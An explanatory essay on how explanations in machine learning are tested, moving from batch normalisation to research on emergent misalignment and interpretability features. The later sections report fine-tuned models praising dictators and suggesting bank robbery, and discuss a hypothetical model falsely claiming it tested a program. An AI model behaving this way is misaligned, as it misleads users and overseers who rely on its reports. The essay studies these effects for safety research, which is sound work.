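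Ioffe and Szegedy had an appealing explanation for why batch normalisation worked. When training adjusts the early layers, the inputs to the later layers change too, so each later layer has to keep adapting. They called the change in inputs internal covariate shift, and thought batch normalisation reduced it.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps training by reducing internal covariate shift. They reintroduced the shift by adding random noise, with a constantly changing average and spread, after each normalisation step. The network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than one without it, although its layers' inputs were less stable than those in either of the other networks.

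This was a good test because the two explanations predicted different results. If batch normalisation helped by keeping the inputs stable, making them unstable should have removed most of the benefit.

Santurkar and colleagues suggested that batch normalisation helps by making the loss "smoother", so that a small change in the parameters doesn't suddenly change the slope that training follows. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a proof that batch normalisation can make the loss much less steep in certain situations. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a more specific account for networks with shortcuts around their layers. In this account, batch normalisation makes the network rely mostly on the shortcuts at the start of training, so it behaves like a shallower network.

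"Smoother" could become an empty explanation too, if it only meant "easier to train". But researchers can measure how quickly the slope changes, so they could find a smooth network that still trains badly. The old name is still in use. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) introduces internal covariate shift as a known issue for deep networks. The shift does happen, but that doesn't make it the reason batch normalisation works.

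### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. "Misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended, and "emergent" here means that nobody trained the model to behave that way in general. This sense of "emergent" has little to do with model size, unlike the one in Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities.

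*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model in Betley's experiment gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the bad code as well as on the code itself.

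Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to somebody who needed money quickly. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, then looked for the cause inside the model:

1. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. It found 2.1 million.
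2. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen after the bad training.
3. They added each of these to the original model to see whether it misbehaved, and subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models to see whether they improved.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated them most.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm. The team suggests that a model learns many such characters from its original training text. Training on bad car advice strengthens a bad character because that character makes such advice more likely. The character also has opinions about crime and dictators, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

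This explanation was useful in practice because the toxic-persona feature gave early warning of misalignment. It became more active when just 5% of the new training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on tests of misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only with larger shares of bad data. The misbehaviour was also easy to reverse, and 35 steps of training on secure code almost eliminated it.

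Researchers have since found more evidence that the characters exist before the bad training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four other models and traced the important features to web pages about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before the bad training partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

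Nadaf looked for the character before any bad training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once after telling it the speaker was reckless and once after telling it the speaker was careful, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. He then trained the model on bad data while blocking the directions in which the activity had differed. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the recorded difference to the activity of a model with no bad training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

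These numbers are striking, but they come from one model. Blocking the pattern also kept the model from learning much of the narrow bad behaviour, which may be part of the reason it stayed well behaved on other questions. Nadaf also failed to reproduce Betley's comparison in the models' answers. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after the "educational" version. He did find a small difference of the expected kind in the first adjustment that training makes.

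### Whether a feature called "deception" explains a lie

Some of the features that Vetter and colleagues found are related to deception. Suppose a model falsely tells a user that it has tested a program, and a researcher finds that a feature labelled "deception" was active at the time. Does the feature's activity explain the lie?

If labeling a feature "deception" only means that it is active when the model lies, then "the model lied because its deception feature was active" is close to a dormitive explanation. It identifies where to look in the model but doesn't otherwise explain why the model lied.

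A feature's label may be inaccurate, because researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it. A feature that responds to stories about liars might also be active when a model honestly summarises a spy novel. To check whether a feature represents deception, someone could compare a lie with an honest mistake. If the model makes the same false statement in both cases but has good evidence against it in only one, a deception feature should be active only in that one.

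Suppressing the feature can provide causal evidence that its label can't. If the model's output then correctly states that the tests weren't run, the feature was probably part of the cause. Li and colleagues got the same sort of evidence by changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. The researcher would also need to suppress other features of similar strength, as Nadaf did with his random directions, and check that the output still mentioned tests.

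Interventions can also show where a label is misleading. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, although its name might suggest that it makes a model worse in every way. One of the sarcasm features did produce errors. Wrong answers that come from imitating a sarcastic character aren't meant to be believed, so "deception" would be the wrong word for them.

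After a successful intervention, we would still want to know what in the conversation activated the feature and how the feature changed the model's choice of words. Wang and colleagues say their understanding of how features affect behaviour is limited, and researchers may have to study the circuits that connect them. Nanda and colleagues did this for a one-layer network that could only add.
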